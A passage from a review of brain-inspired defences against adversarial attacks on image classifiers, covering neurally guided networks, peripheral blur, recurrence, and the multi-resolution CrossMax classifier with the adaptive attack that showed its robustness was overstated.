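The researchers measured robustness with projected gradient descent at a range of perturbation budgets and reported the area under the accuracy curve, so their results can't be compared directly with AutoAttack scores. The method changes only how the network learns, so it adds no randomness at test time that could mislead an attacker. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports greater robustness to several types of attack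 and less susceptibility to transfer attacks. However, standard attacks are a weaker test than attacks designed for the specific network.

Shao and colleagues then asked what the networks had gained from the brain data. One candidate was a preference for medium-sized detail, between 28 and 56 light-dark cycles across the picture, which people rely on to recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on this band of detail correlated almost perfectly with the gain in robustness (0.98). To test the idea, the researchers trained new networks on pictures with the detail outside the band scrambled. These networks came to rely on the band, but they were less robust than the ordinary network. Training networks to prefer coarse detail made them only modestly more robust, although it changed their preferences far more than the brain data had. A preference for certain sizes of detail therefore seems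 to be mostly a by-product of becoming more like the brain, and copying it alone would add little robustness.

### Blurred side vision and feedback

Blur away from the centre of view may keep fine-grained perturbations from reaching the brain. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) compares this loss of detail with what adversarially trained networks ignore. The researchers generated pictures from such a network's internal responses to an original picture and tested whether people could tell the two apart in peripheral vision. People could not tell them apart at slightly more than 30 degrees from the centre of view. Their ability to do so changed with distance from the centre much as it did for pictures made with standard models of peripheral vision.

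This suggests that adversarially trained networks and side vision discard similar information. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy, so it does not show that blur protects anyone. People also don't normally view pictures 30 degrees from the centre of their gaze. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the left and right edges of the photographs were only about 7 degrees from the centre.

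Interest in feedback grew after Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with briefly shown pictures. A network can imitate feedback with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer or an earlier one.

Recurrence does not by itself stop a white-box attack. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same thing as a deeper network that reuses some of its weights, so an attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the answer. Dapello and colleagues tested a recurrent network, CORnet-S, in 2020. Without the V1 model, its accuracy fell almost to chance under the stronger attacks, which had an L-infinity budget of only 1/255. The recurrent connections in CORnet-S stay within one stage, so this result doesn't show whether signals from later stages to earlier ones would help.

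### Several resolutions and small shifts

Even when people look steadily at something, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. These range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), so even the smallest moves the image by more than the roughly 1 arcminute that the centre of the eye can resolve. The usual explanation is that the jumps stop the image from fading. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan suggested that microsaccades also make vision more robust, and built a classifier on this idea.

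The classifier receives four versions of a CIFAR picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each version has its own random noise, random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. An attacker has to find one perturbation that works on all four versions despite the random changes.

A second part of the defence does not imitate the eye. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network's last layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax:

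1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer dominates by giving large numbers.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives that class, so that one enthusiastic layer can't carry a class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest of the remaining scores, and choose the class for which this is largest.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the multi-resolution network alone had a robust accuracy of 41% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score about zero. CrossMax over the layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks gave 72%, all without adversarial training. That was close to the Livermore network's 73.71%. With some adversarial training, the 72% rose to 78%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best scores were 48% without adversarial training and 51% with it. Most of these scores came from only 128 test pictures.

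### How random noise can mislead an attacker

If a network adds random noise, the direction that a standard attack computes at each step depends partly on that noise, so the next step may point somewhere else. CrossMax can also make the best direction change abruptly, because it takes the score for a class from whichever layer is third-highest, and a small change to the picture can put a different layer in that position. The attack may then fail even though a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

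Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the attack originally used to evaluate this defence. They altered the classifier so that every picture was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the attack's allowed range. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure robustness.

They then built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for this particular defence. To deal with the noise, they averaged the attacker's calculation over many random draws:

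$$g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_k(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here t_k is one random set of noise, shifts and colour changes, f is the classifier, L is its loss for the correct label y, and g is the attack's direction. Averaging K draws shrinks the random errors in g by a factor of √K, so 100 draws reduce them to about a tenth. To avoid the abrupt changes, the researchers replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed the perturbation on that version, and transferred it to the real classifier.

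| Attack at 8/255 (each of the middle rows adds to the one above) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a different number of steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
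| Stronger of this attack and a second adaptive one, picture by picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy on 100 test pictures, for networks without adversarial training.*

Most of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore arose because the attack failed. The drop from 62% to 11% is far too large to be explained by the small number of pictures. Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of random draws affected the result up to about 100 draws. The 2020 test of the V1 model averaged only ten per step, so its score of 51.1% may be somewhat too high, although a different network with different noise may need fewer draws.

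Zhang and colleagues originally reported that the defence had almost no robustness. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the already perturbed image, so the total change could reach 160/255. They acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack.

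Fort ran his own attack, within the proper perturbation limit, on a stronger version of the classifier and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is compatible with the 14% for the weaker version. Zhang and colleagues could not test the networks behind the 72% and 78% scores because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Those scores are probably much too high as well, because they come from the same kind of evaluation that proved misleading for the released version.

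Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the classifier. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the classifier that a picture of a house now showed a road and a picture of the sea now showed a mountain. These pictures resemble the Livermore researchers' invalid images, but two selected pictures and a short list of answers can't show how common such images are. Zhang and colleagues saw meaningful changes in some of their attacked pictures and none in others. In the Livermore study, about 7% of the test set was invalid, so invalid images are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the drop from 62% to 11%.

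### What a failed copy implies about human vision

So far, no feature copied from the visual system has made a classifier strongly robust to adaptive attacks at the usual perturbation sizes without adversarial training. Some features still help. The multi-resolution classifier kept 11% to 14% accuracy where an ordinary network keeps almost none, and the V1 model helped against perturbations of up to 1/255. Networks matched to human brain scans may have a more durable advantage, but they still need testing against attacks designed to break them.

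According to Zhang and colleagues, only three approaches to robustness have held up: adversarial training, training for a mathematical guarantee, and randomised smoothing. In randomised smoothing, a network classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of a picture, and the combined answer comes with a probabilistic guarantee. This method shows that noise can work as a defence, but its guarantee comes from the statistics of many noisy copies and does not depend on any resemblance to neurons.

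Each copy reproduces one feature of the visual system in simplified form and leaves the rest of the network ordinary, so a failure shows only that this feature, in this form, is not enough, and not that human vision is fragile. People's protection might come from a combination of features, from one that nobody has tried, or from the way people learn to see. Researchers may also have copied a by-product of robustness instead of its cause, as with the preference for medium-sized detail.

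However, the multi-resolution classifier is another reason not to infer robustness from failed attacks on people. Even a standard white-box attack made it look far more robust than it was, because the attack did not account for the classifier's noise or its unusual way of combining answers. Human vision is also noisy, and the eye keeps moving, so attacks on people could fail for similar reasons.
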